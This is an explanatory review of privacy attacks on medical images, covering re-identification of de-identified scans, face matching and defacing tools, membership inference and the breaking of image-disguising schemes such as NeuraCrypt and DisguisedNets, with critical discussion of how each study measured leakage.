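# Privacy attacks on medical images: reconstruction, membership inference and the measurement of leakage

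## What is being protected in a medical image, and from whom?

A privacy attack on a medical image is an attempt to learn something about a patient that the holder of the image meant to keep private. The attacker may start from the image, an altered copy of it, or a computer model trained on it. The subject has grown because hospitals now share scans in bulk, largely so that others can use them to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Before sharing a scan, a hospital may remove names and faces, scramble the pixels or encrypt the file. The result is a protected image, and whatever an attacker can still learn from it is the residual leakage.

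Most radiology departments store scans in DICOM, a format that combines the pixels with a header of metadata such as the patient's name, age and scan date. Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group*, distinguish direct identifiers, such as a record number, from indirect ones, such as age or location, which single someone out only when combined with other knowledge. They treat sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis, separately. They use "de-identification" to mean removing information that might allow someone to trace the patient, and they regard zero risk afterwards as "impractical if not impossible".

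The pixels of a medical image may still identify a patient after the header is cleaned, because they may contain burned-in text, jewellery or, on a head scan, enough of the facial surface to rebuild a face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, recount that in 2017 Google cancelled a release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health told the company that the images still contained personal information.

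### The picture, the patient and the diagnosis

A chest X-ray of Anna, an invented patient, shows a small nodule in her left lung. Three things could leak: the picture, Anna's identity, and the clinical content, meaning the information about her health.

Suppose an attacker obtains a scrambled copy of Anna's image and restores a blurry version of it. The ribs and the outline of the heart are visible, but the nodule is too blurred to see and the image shows no name. The attacker has recovered the picture without learning Anna's identity or her diagnosis.

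Now suppose the hospital released only a list of numbers computed from each scan, and no pictures. The attacker has another X-ray of Anna from a different clinic, computes the same kind of numbers from it and finds one record that matches. The attacker now knows that Anna was a patient at this hospital, but little else if the hospital X-rays everyone with a cough and published no diagnoses.

An attacker could instead run a nodule detector on those numbers and find that it flags record 4,017. Clinical content has then leaked, but the attacker has no picture and doesn't know whose record it is.

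Each of these leaks is fairly mild alone, and the serious harm usually comes from combining them. In the scenario that Packhäuser and colleagues describe, an attacker compares an X-ray of a known person with every image in a public dataset, finds the match, and reads the diagnosis, treatment history and clinic listed beside it. This can work even if the publisher removed every name correctly. Sometimes a single leak is enough, since knowing that Anna is in a collection of brain tumour scans reveals her diagnosis.

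This matters for measurement because many studies judge leakage by comparing the attacker's picture with the original. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images and gives a score from -1 to 1. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a score in decibels that falls as the average squared difference between pixels grows. A perceptual hash is a short bit string designed to be similar for images that look alike. Because all of these measure how similar the pictures are, Anna's blurry X-ray could score well even if the nodule were missing, and a version that scored badly might still show enough of her ribs for a matching program to identify her.

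### Where an attacker meets the data

The simplest case is the de-identified file, in which the pixels are more or less intact. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify a file, as summarised in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026). One is to remove 18 categories of identifiers, provided the data holder has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify anyone. The other is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The image keeps its medical value, but it still shows the patient's anatomy.

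A hospital that rents computing power from a cloud company may not want the company to see its scans. One option is image disguising, in which the hospital transforms the scans using a secret key and the cloud company trains a model on the transformed images, which people cannot read. Encryption that permits calculation on the encrypted data gives stronger guarantees, but Rojas, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Secure-by-Disguise* that it typically requires several orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary deep learning. Encryption is also reversible by design. The European Data Protection Board, in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), therefore treats it as different from anonymisation and asks whether someone without the key could still decrypt the data.

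The remaining forms all come from neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A developer trains it by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring the error in its output and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter changed. Because the gradient depends on the images in the batch, it can contain information about them.

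An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image. Images that are alike in the features the network has learned to detect tend to get similar lists. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) examines five networks that turn a brain scan into between 384 and 2,048 numbers.

Institutions share embeddings and gradients as substitutes for scans. In federated learning, several hospitals train a common model by exchanging gradients or similar updates, while the images stay at each hospital. The Radiological Society of North America warns in *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks* that attackers can use these gradients to infer or reconstruct information about the training data.

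After training, the developer may put the model behind a web page, sell access by the query, or publish its parameters for download. If the model generates images, outsiders can also examine its synthetic scans. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a generic brain MRI "with mild motion artifact" and receives a near-replica of a real patient's scan. The worry is common. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (2025) links such copying to datasets that contain the same image or caption several times.

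### What the attacker already has

A protection that defeats one attacker may fail against another who knows slightly more, so a result means little without a description of the attacker. Rojas and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud company, which does its job correctly but looks at any data it handles. Their weak attacker knows the disguising method and the model's design but lacks the key. Their strong attacker also has a limited number of leaked original images paired with their disguised versions, and tries to restore other disguised images.

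If a protection method has no key, anyone with the software can run it on their own scans to produce pairs of original and protected images. An adaptive attacker knows the protection method and has trained on images protected by it. A method that has only faced attackers unfamiliar with it has been tested only weakly.

Attacks on a trained model are usually classified by the attacker's access to it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack black-box if the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, and white-box if the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Publishing a model for download gives everyone white-box access.

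The attacker may also hold a candidate scan, meaning an image of the person they are looking for. Bajar and colleagues give the example of a patient who has had MRI scans at several clinics. Someone with access to one clinic's scans searches for the patient in the embeddings that another clinic has released. Clunie and colleagues distinguish searching a collection for a known person from picking a record and searching for its owner. The second kind of search needs a register of the population, and such registers usually contain little detail.

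The EDPB gives the example of an imaginary research institute deciding whom to protect a table of health data from. Its list includes staff with authorised access, people who receive the data by mistake, hackers, public authorities, and anyone who obtains the data from one of them. The institute leaves out the patients' friends and relatives because it considers a leak unlikely to reach them. On this view, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. Clunie and colleagues are stricter because they write about images that anyone may download. They treat an attack as certain and consider only whether it would succeed.

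### The attacks

A reconstruction attack tries to recover all or part of an image from a protected version of it, from shared training signals or from a trained model. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes data reconstruction, which produces something close to a specific training example, from model inversion, which produces a generic representative of a class. For example, inverting a model that classifies pneumonia might produce a convincing X-ray of pneumonia that doesn't match any real patient's, and this would not count as reconstruction.

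In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record or patient was in the training data. This can reveal a diagnosis even though it yields no image. If developers trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone identified as part of the training data is also identified as having the disease. An attacker can also use membership inference to check whether a realistic scan obtained from a model is a real one.

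Re-identification links an unnamed image to a known person or to another image of that person. Bajar and colleagues use the word only when the attacker can name the match, and call other cases linkage, but the matching procedure is the same. With one of the networks they tested, the closest embedding came from the same patient for up to 99% of scans in the MIRIAD dataset. Searching a national archive would be harder, because MIRIAD has only 69 patients and every scan in the test had at least one true match to find.

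Attribute inference predicts a characteristic that the data holder withheld, without requiring a name or a match. Bajar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings from some patients and used it to predict the recorded sex of others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for women and for men, was 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on MIRIAD.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI can also recognise patients' racial identity in medical images, something clinicians cannot do from a chest X-ray. *RadDiff* (2026) looked for the cues behind such predictions and concluded that they were largely non-biological confounders, such as differences in how often each group's X-rays looked normal. The source of the cues may not matter to a patient whose race someone has predicted, but it affects whether the same prediction would work at another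 hospital.

It is hard to decide which inferences count as leakage. If a study shows that smokers get lung cancer, anyone can infer something about a smoker who never took part. The EDPB addresses this by comparing two releases, one made with a person's record and one without it. If the inference about that person works equally well from both, it came from knowledge about the population and not from their data. Differential privacy builds on a similar comparison and sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation.

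### Counting hits and false alarms

Most of these attacks produce a score, and the attacker says "yes" when the score is above a cut-off they have chosen. The table gives invented counts for a membership inference attack on 100 scans that were in the training data (members) and 1,000 that were not.

| Cut-off | Members flagged (of 100) | Non-members flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
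|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Lenient | 60 | 200 | 60% | 20% |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. The attack catches more members with the lenient cut-off, but only 60 of the 260 candidates it flags are members, compared with 10 of 11 with the strict cut-off.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises the attack's performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. It is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plotting the two rates against each other and joining the invented points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.71. The attack exposes ten patients almost without error, even though this AUC alone would make it look mediocre.

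The EDPB reasons similarly. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, but not if the attacker cannot tell which guess is correct.

Packhäuser and colleagues tested a network on 50,000 pairs of chest X-rays from the same patient and 50,000 pairs from different patients. It recognised 46,434 of the same-patient pairs and wrongly matched 889 of the others, a true positive rate of 92.9% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. Its AUC was 0.994.

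But half of those pairs were deliberately drawn from the same patient, while in a real search nearly every comparison is between images of different patients. The public collection they used, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images. At a false positive rate of 1.8%, comparing one X-ray with all of them would produce about 2,000 false matches and a handful of true ones. However, when the researchers ranked the candidates and kept only the most similar image for each X-ray, it came from the right patient 99.6% of the time.

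## Can a de-identified scan be matched to its patient?

An attacker who has another image of the same person can often match a de-identified scan to it. Researchers have matched chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs in collections without names. Naming the patient is harder because the attacker must also know whose reference image they have.

### How a network learns to match scans

The training data for a matching network only needs to show which images come from the same patient, without naming the patient. Public research datasets usually show this because they give each patient a number.

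Packhäuser and colleagues used a siamese network, which passes two X-rays through identical copies of one network and combines the outputs into a single score for how likely the X-rays are to show the same person. Training adjusts the parameters so that pairs from the same patient tend to score high and other pairs low.

Another common method works on three images at a time. Gaspar Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, took one image of a patient (the anchor, *a*), another image of the same patient (the positive, *p*) and an image of someone else (the negative, *n*). The network turns each into an embedding, and training reduces this error:

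error = max( d(*a*, *p*) − d(*a*, *n*) + α, 0 )

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin. Suppose Anna's two X-rays lie 5 units apart, a stranger's X-ray lies 6 units from the one used as the anchor, and the margin is 3. The error is 5 − 6 + 3 = 2, so training pulls Anna's images together and pushes the stranger's away. The error reaches zero once the stranger's X-ray is at least 3 units farther from the anchor than Anna's second X-ray. To match a new scan, the attacker looks for the nearest embedding, which can work even for patients who were never in the training data.

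Packhäuser and colleagues used ChestX-ray14 images from 30,805 patients. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 800,000 pairs of X-rays raised the AUC from 0.861 to 0.990. Redrawing the different-patient pairs in every round of training raised it to the final 0.994, and the model classified 95.55% of the test pairs correctly.

A network can get a high score just by recognising an object such as a patient's pacemaker. The researchers checked for this by testing two small sets of X-rays, one with visible foreign objects and one without, and the network performed about equally well on both. Maps of the regions that drove its decisions highlighted the ribs, the lungs and the outline of the chest. New disease in a later X-ray made almost no difference to performance, but a longer gap between X-rays lowered it. A version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a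 year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. The network also worked without further training on CheXpert, a separate public collection, with an AUC of 0.987.

Gaspar Alves and colleagues later tested how well several methods could find a patient's other X-ray among 1,000 candidates, each from a different person. Their own network ranked the right one first 92.3% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the method of Packhäuser and colleagues and 9.6% for SSIM. SSIM did far better than chance, but relying on it alone would have greatly underestimated the risk of matching these X-rays to their patients.

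### Brains and eyes

Matching brain scans may not require training a model. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, used MRI scans from which software had removed everything except the brain. They aligned the brains and evened out their brightness with standard research tools, then compared them using ordinary similarity measures, including SSIM. Matching was near-perfect across different scanners and even in people whose cognition had declined. The alignment was essential, which probably explains why SSIM did much better here than on X-rays, where posture and scale vary.

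The largest of these tests involved 227 people from a long-running Alzheimer's study, nearly all with scans taken no more than three years apart. That is a small pool to search, but the test shows that an attacker would need little specialised skill.

Releasing embeddings instead of brain scans does not reliably prevent them from being matched to patients. Bajar and colleagues ran their closest-match search on two datasets with each of their five networks, then repeated it using 15 conventional measurements of brain anatomy instead of a neural network.

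| Representation | What the network had trained on | Correct patient, OASIS-2 | Correct patient, MIRIAD | Accuracy for sex, OASIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% |
| DINO-ViT | Natural images | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| SAM-Med3D | Mixed medical scans | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
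| 15 brain measurements | None | 75.0% | 99.9% | not reported |

None of these networks was trained to recognise patients. DINO-ViT was not even trained on medical images, yet on OASIS-2 it beat two of the three networks built for brain MRI. The 15 measurements also did well, which suggests that much of the identifying information lies in the shape of the brain. A network that describes anatomy faithfully is therefore likely to pick it up.

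On OASIS-2, SAM-Med3D's embeddings were the worst for finding a patient but among the best for predicting the patient's sex. They were also much worse for finding patients on OASIS-2 than on MIRIAD, where patients had more scans each and shorter gaps between them. A hospital that tested only one dataset could easily misjudge the risk.

Matching retinal images to patients is more disputed. In July 2025 Nebbia and colleagues reported that they could match patients from two kinds of retinal image and from chest X-rays, using embeddings from medical foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. Bajar and colleagues objected that the study never defined its attacker. In a published reply, Engelmann and colleagues went further and argued that near-identical images in the test set could explain the matches.

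This is a serious objection. If a clinic photographs Anna's left eye twice in one visit and both pictures end up in the collection, almost any measure of similarity will pair them. Matching is harder for an attacker whose photograph comes from another clinic and another year.

Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues removed the near-duplicates in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026). They trained a network specifically to recognise eyes, using 227,004 photographs from a long-running Dutch population study, then had it search through thousands of eyes from two other studies. It ranked the correct eye first in 97.2% of searches in UK Biobank and 97.6% in AREDS, an American study of eye disease. Leaving the near-duplicates in raised these figures only to 97.5% and 98.3%. Blur had a larger effect, lowering the figure to 93.5% for the lower-quality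 half of the UK Biobank photographs.

Retinas do identify people, but that doesn't support the 2025 claim, which was about networks not trained for identification. Vargas Quiros and colleagues describe the earlier matching rates as considerably below those for radiology. The brain results are better evidence that general-purpose networks can identify patients without being trained to, because Bajar and colleagues could still match scans after excluding 185 back-to-back repeat scans from MIRIAD.

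The retinal system was built to find images filed under the wrong person, which sometimes happens in hospitals and research studies. It can find these mistakes because it recognises individual eyes. In the Dutch test set, experts confirmed that about 0.6% of the photographs had the wrong identity. An attacker could use the same tool to re-identify people, and the researchers plan to release it only to verified users who sign a licence.

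In March 2026 a commentary by Rui Santos and colleagues took a calmer view of the privacy risks of foundation models. According to *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they argued that predicting someone's age, sex or ethnicity is very different from identifying them, and that linkage is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". The distinction between prediction and identification is sound. The point about intent is weaker, because it reassures a hospital worried about accidental linkage but offers little reassurance about attackers, who have intent by definition.

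The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes the commentary as giving "re-identification rates up to 94 per cent" for retinal images, while AuntMinnie gives 94% as the accuracy for predicting demographic attributes. These are very different claims, so the figure needs checking against the original study before anyone repeats it.

### From a match to a name

Suppose an attacker finds that record 4,017 in one collection and record 88 in another show the same brain. This links the two records, but it identifies the patient only if one of them comes with a name. Re-identification therefore depends on whether the attacker has a reference collection of named scans.

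For most scans, such a collection would have to come from a hospital or clinic. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) accept that studies using internal hospital records have matched people successfully, but argue that an outsider is not reasonably likely to have those records because hospitals restrict and monitor access to them.

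A panel of brain-imaging researchers rated 34 types of data, from raw scans to summary tables, and sorted them into three classes. "Identifiable" data contain features that could readily identify a person. "Distinctive" data contain a pattern unique to the individual, but linking that pattern to a person takes considerable expertise. Data in the third class are unlikely to contain either. On these ratings, between 38% and 67% of the data types could be shared with minimal restrictions, subject to safeguards that depend on the setting. The panel considered the risk from wholly synthetic scans unclear.

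The range is wide, and the figures are expert judgements, not the results of attacks. The panel also rated only brains without visible abnormalities. Hospital collections include many scans showing tumours, strokes and surgical scars, some of which would make a patient easier to identify.

The Pernet panel's argument about locked hospital records is much stronger when the attacker is a stranger on the internet, who probably has no archive of named MRI scans. A hospital employee might have one, and a criminal might have stolen one.

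The reference can also be something other than a scan. Pernet and colleagues give the example of a neighbour who knows that a woman took part in a study and uses her age and occupation to find her row in the participant table. In *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility of matching a de-identified X-ray to its written report, even if the hospital had deliberately kept the two apart. Someone could do this with a model that was trained on X-rays paired with their reports and places both in a shared embedding space.

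### Faces in head scans

Head scans are a special case because they can be compared with ordinary photographs. Software can render a patient's face from a high-resolution MRI or CT scan, and millions of people have posted photographs of themselves online under their own names.

*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) summarises two experiments in which Schwarz and colleagues tried to match volunteers to their MRI scans. In 2019, a commercial face recognition program picked the correct scan for 70 of 84 people (83%) from their photographs. By 2021, an updated program reached 97% in a group of 157. Pernet and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 182 people in which free programs identified up to 59% and commercial ones between 92% and 98%.

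The usual defence is defacing. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) distinguishes skull-stripping, which removes all tissue except the brain, from narrower tools, which remove features such as the eyes, nose, mouth and ears and are designed to preserve the rest of the head. In the 2021 experiment, three common tools of the narrower kind cut the match rate from 97% to between 3% and 10%. But when the researchers filled in the missing area with an average face, the rate rose to between 28% and 38%.

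Each of those volunteers was in a pool of at most 157 candidates. Jwa and colleagues wanted to know how well matching would work across a whole city. No dataset contains enough paired scans and photographs to test this, so they simulated it. They gave each simulated person 1,000 random features, added noise until a simple matching program did about as well as face recognition had done on 157 people, and then enlarged the population, using population sizes from Pittsburgh.

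| Who the attacker must search | Number of people | Correct match, defaced scan | Correct match, face filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original experiment | 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| Black women aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Women aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Women aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Adults aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The estimate is therefore 0.03% to 0.8% for ordinary defaced scans in a realistic population, and 0.6% to 8.6% if the attacker is skilled enough to fill in the face. Jwa and colleagues call the upper end of the second range concerning. The simulation favors the attacker by assuming they have a photograph of every candidate. But it may also understate the risk, because datasets often give a patient's exact age, which would shrink the pool further, and face recognition has had several years to improve since 2021.

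The averages can also mislead, because the simulation gives everyone the same amount of noise. In the experiment, though, the tools left part of the face in 3% to 13% of scans, and the program matched those scans with high accuracy. A 10% match rate may therefore mean that about one patient in ten is badly exposed and the others hardly at all. For those exposed patients, the risk in a large city could be far higher than 0.03%.

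It therefore matters how often defacing fails. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four defacing tools on scans from 185 cancer patients. A face recognition program scored each defaced scan against the original scans, so a lower AUC means better protection.

| Tool | Method | AUC across scan types |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshear | Cuts the face off along a plane | 0.61–0.74 |
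| Carina's deidentifier | Blurs the face | 0.59–0.80 |
| mri_reface | Substitutes an average face | 0.70–0.91 |
| biometric_mask | Removes part of the face | 0.76–0.94 |

Wang and colleagues had no photographs of the patients, so these numbers do not measure how often someone could identify a patient from a picture online. They also excluded scans on which a tool had visibly failed, which is reasonable for comparing the tools at their best. But a hospital that processes thousands of scans without checking each one will release some of the failures.

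Quickshear protected best but also damaged the image most. In the brain patients, it changed the measured volume of the oral cavity by an average of 87%, which would make the scan useless for planning radiation near the mouth. Although biometric_mask protected least, it still changed the oral cavity's volume by 69%. Carina's tool protected second best and left the volumes of the structures largely intact. The researchers favoured it and mri_reface as compromises.

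Blurry scans also need defacing. A PET scan shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer and gives only a crude picture of the face. *Exploring de-anonymization risks in PET imaging* (2024) describes matching PET faces from 853 patient scans to faces from CT scans. The right CT face was among the ten best candidates 72% of the time. Adding more than 10,000 other faces lowered this only to 71%, although the added pictures may have been easy to rule out.

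Even perfect defacing only prevents a scan from being matched to photographs of the patient's face. Bajar and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with four defacing methods, they could still match 66% to 73% of people by their brains. Preventing this would require altering the anatomy shown in the scan, and an anonymizer that does so needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

The black bar that doctors put over the eyes in ordinary photographs is an older form of defacing. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, covered parts of 8,702 synthetic portraits, filled in the gaps with an image generator and used a face verification program to check whether each result matched the original. The program matched 98.9% of the portraits when only the eyes had been covered, and 33.9% when the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth had all been covered.

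These rates probably overstate what an attacker could do, because the test compared each rebuilt face with the picture it came from, which had the same pose, lighting and uncovered skin. An attacker would normally have a different photograph. The test also included no pairs of different people, so it gives no false positive rate. Still, these results seem to offer little support for using the black bar.

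### A face from a pelvic scan

Defacing would not protect a patient's identity if an attacker could reconstruct the face from a scan of another part of the body. Simkó (2026), in *MirrorNet*, reports doing this with pelvic CT scans. According to the abstract, the model recovers "a recognisable likeness of the patient" from a scan it has not seen before.

The scans came from 180 people in a de-identified public dataset, and Simkó had no photographs of them. Simkó instead paired each scan with a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection of portraits, and the network learned to produce that photograph from the scan. For patients held out of training, Simkó compared the network's output with the stranger's face assigned to them.

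A network could memorise which stranger's portrait was paired with each scan it trained on. It could not work out the pairing for a new patient, because a man's pelvis contains no information about which portrait a researcher has attached to it. The image the network produced therefore did not show the patient.

The reported error doesn't help show whether a scan can be matched to its patient. Simkó gives a mean absolute error of 0.163 between the generated face and the assigned one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the network's outputs do, pixels are off on average by about a sixth of the range from black to white. Simkó gives no baseline for comparison, such as the error from drawing the same average male face for every patient. Simkó also didn't test whether a person or a face recognition program could pick the right man out of a line-up.

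The paper lists gender among the characteristics the network recovered well, but every photograph in the experiment showed a man. It attributes the missing beards and facial expressions to the time between the photograph and the scan, but the two came from different people.

Simkó concludes that hospitals should treat cross-sectional scans as biometric data. The studies that matched brain scans provide some support for this, but MirrorNet does not.

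## Can a disguised or encrypted image be restored?

Anyone with the key can restore an encrypted scan exactly, but the scan should reveal almost nothing without the key. Disguised images are less secure because a model has to be able to learn from them. Researchers have broken one well-known disguising scheme, though under conditions that its designers consider unrealistic. Another scheme has withstood an attack on medical images, but the people who tested it cannot explain why the attack failed. With either scheme, an outsider may be able to learn the diagnoses without restoring any images.

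### What a disguise has to leave behind

The usual standard for encryption is semantic security, which means the encrypted file reveals nothing about the original to someone without the key. If a hospital encrypts Anna's X-ray and a blank image of the same size, an outsider should be unable to tell which is which. A neural network can't distinguish them either, so it can't learn to diagnose patients from scans encrypted to this standard.

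In *NeuraCrypt*, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) called this standard "overkill" for a hospital that wants to publish scans for AI research. They wanted to hide everything about each file except that it was a chest X-ray and which diseases it showed, since the hospital would publish the diagnoses anyway.

DisguisedNets, a method that Sharma and Chen (2019), in *Disguised-Nets*, designed for cloud computing, cuts each image into small blocks and multiplies each block by a secret matrix:

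disguised block = R × (X + noise)

Here X holds the block's pixel values, R is a random orthogonal matrix, and the noise is optional. Each block position has its own matrix, which stays the same for every image. Together the matrices form the key.

An orthogonal matrix changes the pixel values but preserves the distances between columns of pixels. Suppose R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). A column of two pixels with brightness 100 and 50 becomes 20 and 110. In another patient's image, the same two pixels are 110 and 50, and they become 26 and 118. The disguised values look nothing like the originals, but the two columns are still exactly 10 units apart, so a network can still learn that the images are similar at that spot.

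This also creates a weakness, because a completely black column stays black whichever matrix the hospital chooses. When Sharma and Chen used one matrix for a whole image, they found that these columns revealed some of the content of handwritten digits. They responded by using smaller blocks, shuffling them and adding noise.

The version of DisguisedNets that Rojas and colleagues evaluated can also encrypt each block with AES, a standard cipher. AES is strong when used properly, but here the key for a given position is the same in every image, so identical blocks at that position produce identical output. An outsider can therefore see which images share a block, which a sound encryption scheme would hide.

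With NeuraCrypt, the hospital creates a neural network with random parameters, never trains it and keeps it secret. The hospital cuts each X-ray into 256 patches, passes them through the network, adds a signal that depends on each patch's position and then shuffles the patches, using a new order for every image. Each X-ray becomes an unordered set of 256 lists of 2,048 numbers.

Yala and colleagues trained models to recognise five conditions in two public collections of chest X-rays, with and without NeuraCrypt. The average AUC on one collection was 0.80 in both cases, and on the other it was 0.79 with NeuraCrypt and 0.77 without. Two hospitals could use different secret networks and still train a better model together than either could alone.

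### The break of NeuraCrypt

Yala and colleagues proved that their scheme would be perfectly private in an idealised version that secretly swaps each X-ray for another with the same diagnosis. But a hospital could build this version only if it knew every possible X-ray and its diagnosis. They approximated it with a random network and made clear that the proof did not cover the network. Their own attacks on the network failed, although the same attacks succeeded against a simpler encoder with a single linear layer. They then published a challenge inviting others to attack the network.

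About two months later, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the first part of the challenge. The attacker was given a set of original X-rays and their encodings in a different order, and had to match each X-ray to its encoding. Random guessing would get about one pair right. The attack matched all 14,643 in under six hours on one machine.

Carlini and colleagues started from a small weakness, which let them tell about 70% of the time whether an encoded patch was related to a given original patch. By combining this evidence over whole images, they matched about 2% of the images correctly, and further rounds raised this to 50% and then 100%. They could also recover a close approximation of the secret network. They argue that researchers should abandon a privacy scheme at the first sign of weakness, as cryptographers usually do, because attacks only improve.

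In a reply printed in the same paper, Yala and colleagues accepted that the current version of NeuraCrypt was not secure in this setting, but argued that the setting was unrealistic because an attacker who already had all the original X-rays would have no reason to attack the encodings. A more realistic attacker would have X-rays from elsewhere and perhaps a few of the hospital's own. The second part of their challenge, which tested roughly this situation, remained unsolved.

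The reply is reasonable if the attacker only wants pictures. But NeuraCrypt publishes a diagnosis with each encoding, so someone who had Anna's original X-ray but not her diagnosis could learn it by finding the match. Originals are also not that hard to get. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could have a scan at the hospital and ask for a copy. But that would supply only a few originals, not the full set used in the challenge.

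Carlini and colleagues conceded that their attack did not work if only the encodings were public. They said NeuraCrypt was safe for that use "for now", but advised against relying on it. A hospital cannot recall a dataset once people have downloaded it, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients in it. Several of the researchers had already broken InstaHide, an earlier scheme that blends images together and masks their pixels.

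### How useful are disguised medical images?

Most early tests of DisguisedNets used small pictures of digits, faces and everyday objects. In July 2026 Rojas and colleagues tested it and NeuraCrypt on four medical datasets. One of the team, Keke Chen, had helped design DisguisedNets.

Two of the datasets were for classification, with 1,820 microscope images of breast tissue in two classes and 738 photographs of wounds in six. The researchers measured performance with the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The macro score is the average F1 over the classes.

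The other two datasets involved segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a polyp or wound. The measure for these was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. If a polyp covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels, 48 of them correctly, the Dice coefficient is 0.48.

| Dataset | Measure | Original images | Secret matrices | AES by block |
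|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, 1,820 images | F1 | 0.921–0.965 | About 10% lower | Near random guessing |
| Colonoscopy, 612 images | Dice | About 0.92 | About 0.48 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Diabetic foot wounds, 110 photographs | Dice | About 0.87 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62–0.63 |

The secret matrices also preserved usefulness best on the six-class wound photographs. NeuraCrypt ranked between the matrices and AES on both classification datasets, but the comparison is not entirely fair to it because it needs a different type of network, which scored only 0.844 on the original breast images.

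Disguising each image took between 4 and 74 milliseconds. The optional noise made little difference to performance except at the highest level tested. So a hospital could plausibly use the matrix method to sort images into broad categories, but could not rely on it to outline a tumour for radiation treatment.

The AES result for foot wounds is surprisingly good for images that ought to look random. This may be because the wounds tend to occupy a similar part of each photograph, so a model could do fairly well by marking roughly the same area every time. Rojas and colleagues report no baseline that would test this.

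### An attack that did worse with more data

Sharma and Chen argued that an attacker could not find the secret matrices, which serve as the key, by trying every possibility, because there are far too many. But they assumed that the attacker had no original images paired with their disguised versions, and left the case where such pairs leak to later work.

Rojas and colleagues tested what happens when pairs do leak. Their strong attacker uses linear regression on the pairs to estimate the matrices, then tries to reverse the disguise on other images. In earlier work, the same attack had partly restored small pictures of digits and everyday objects. The main test used two-by-two-pixel blocks, which they considered the easiest case for the attacker.

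They judged the restored images with an "examiner", a network already trained on original images. Sharma and Chen had proposed this as a substitute for a human viewer because they thought pixel-based scores such as PSNR did not capture what people recognise. If the examiner can classify a restored image, the attack has recovered something meaningful.

With up to three leaked pairs, the examiner's F1 score on the restored breast images was about 0.50, no better than random guessing. With 100 pairs it fell to about 0.45. On the colonoscopy images, the Dice coefficient was close to zero however many pairs leaked. Sample images restored with 25 pairs showed no recognisable anatomy.

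The fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is odd, because every leaked pair contains information about the same fixed matrices, so more pairs should improve the estimate or at worst leave it about the same. Rojas and colleagues suggest that errors may build up as the regression fits a high-dimensional transformation, and that larger and more complex images make the matrices harder to estimate. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand the result.

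Neither suggestion fits the design very well. Each block position has its own matrix, which in this test was only two by two. A larger image has more matrices, but that doesn't make any one of them harder to estimate.

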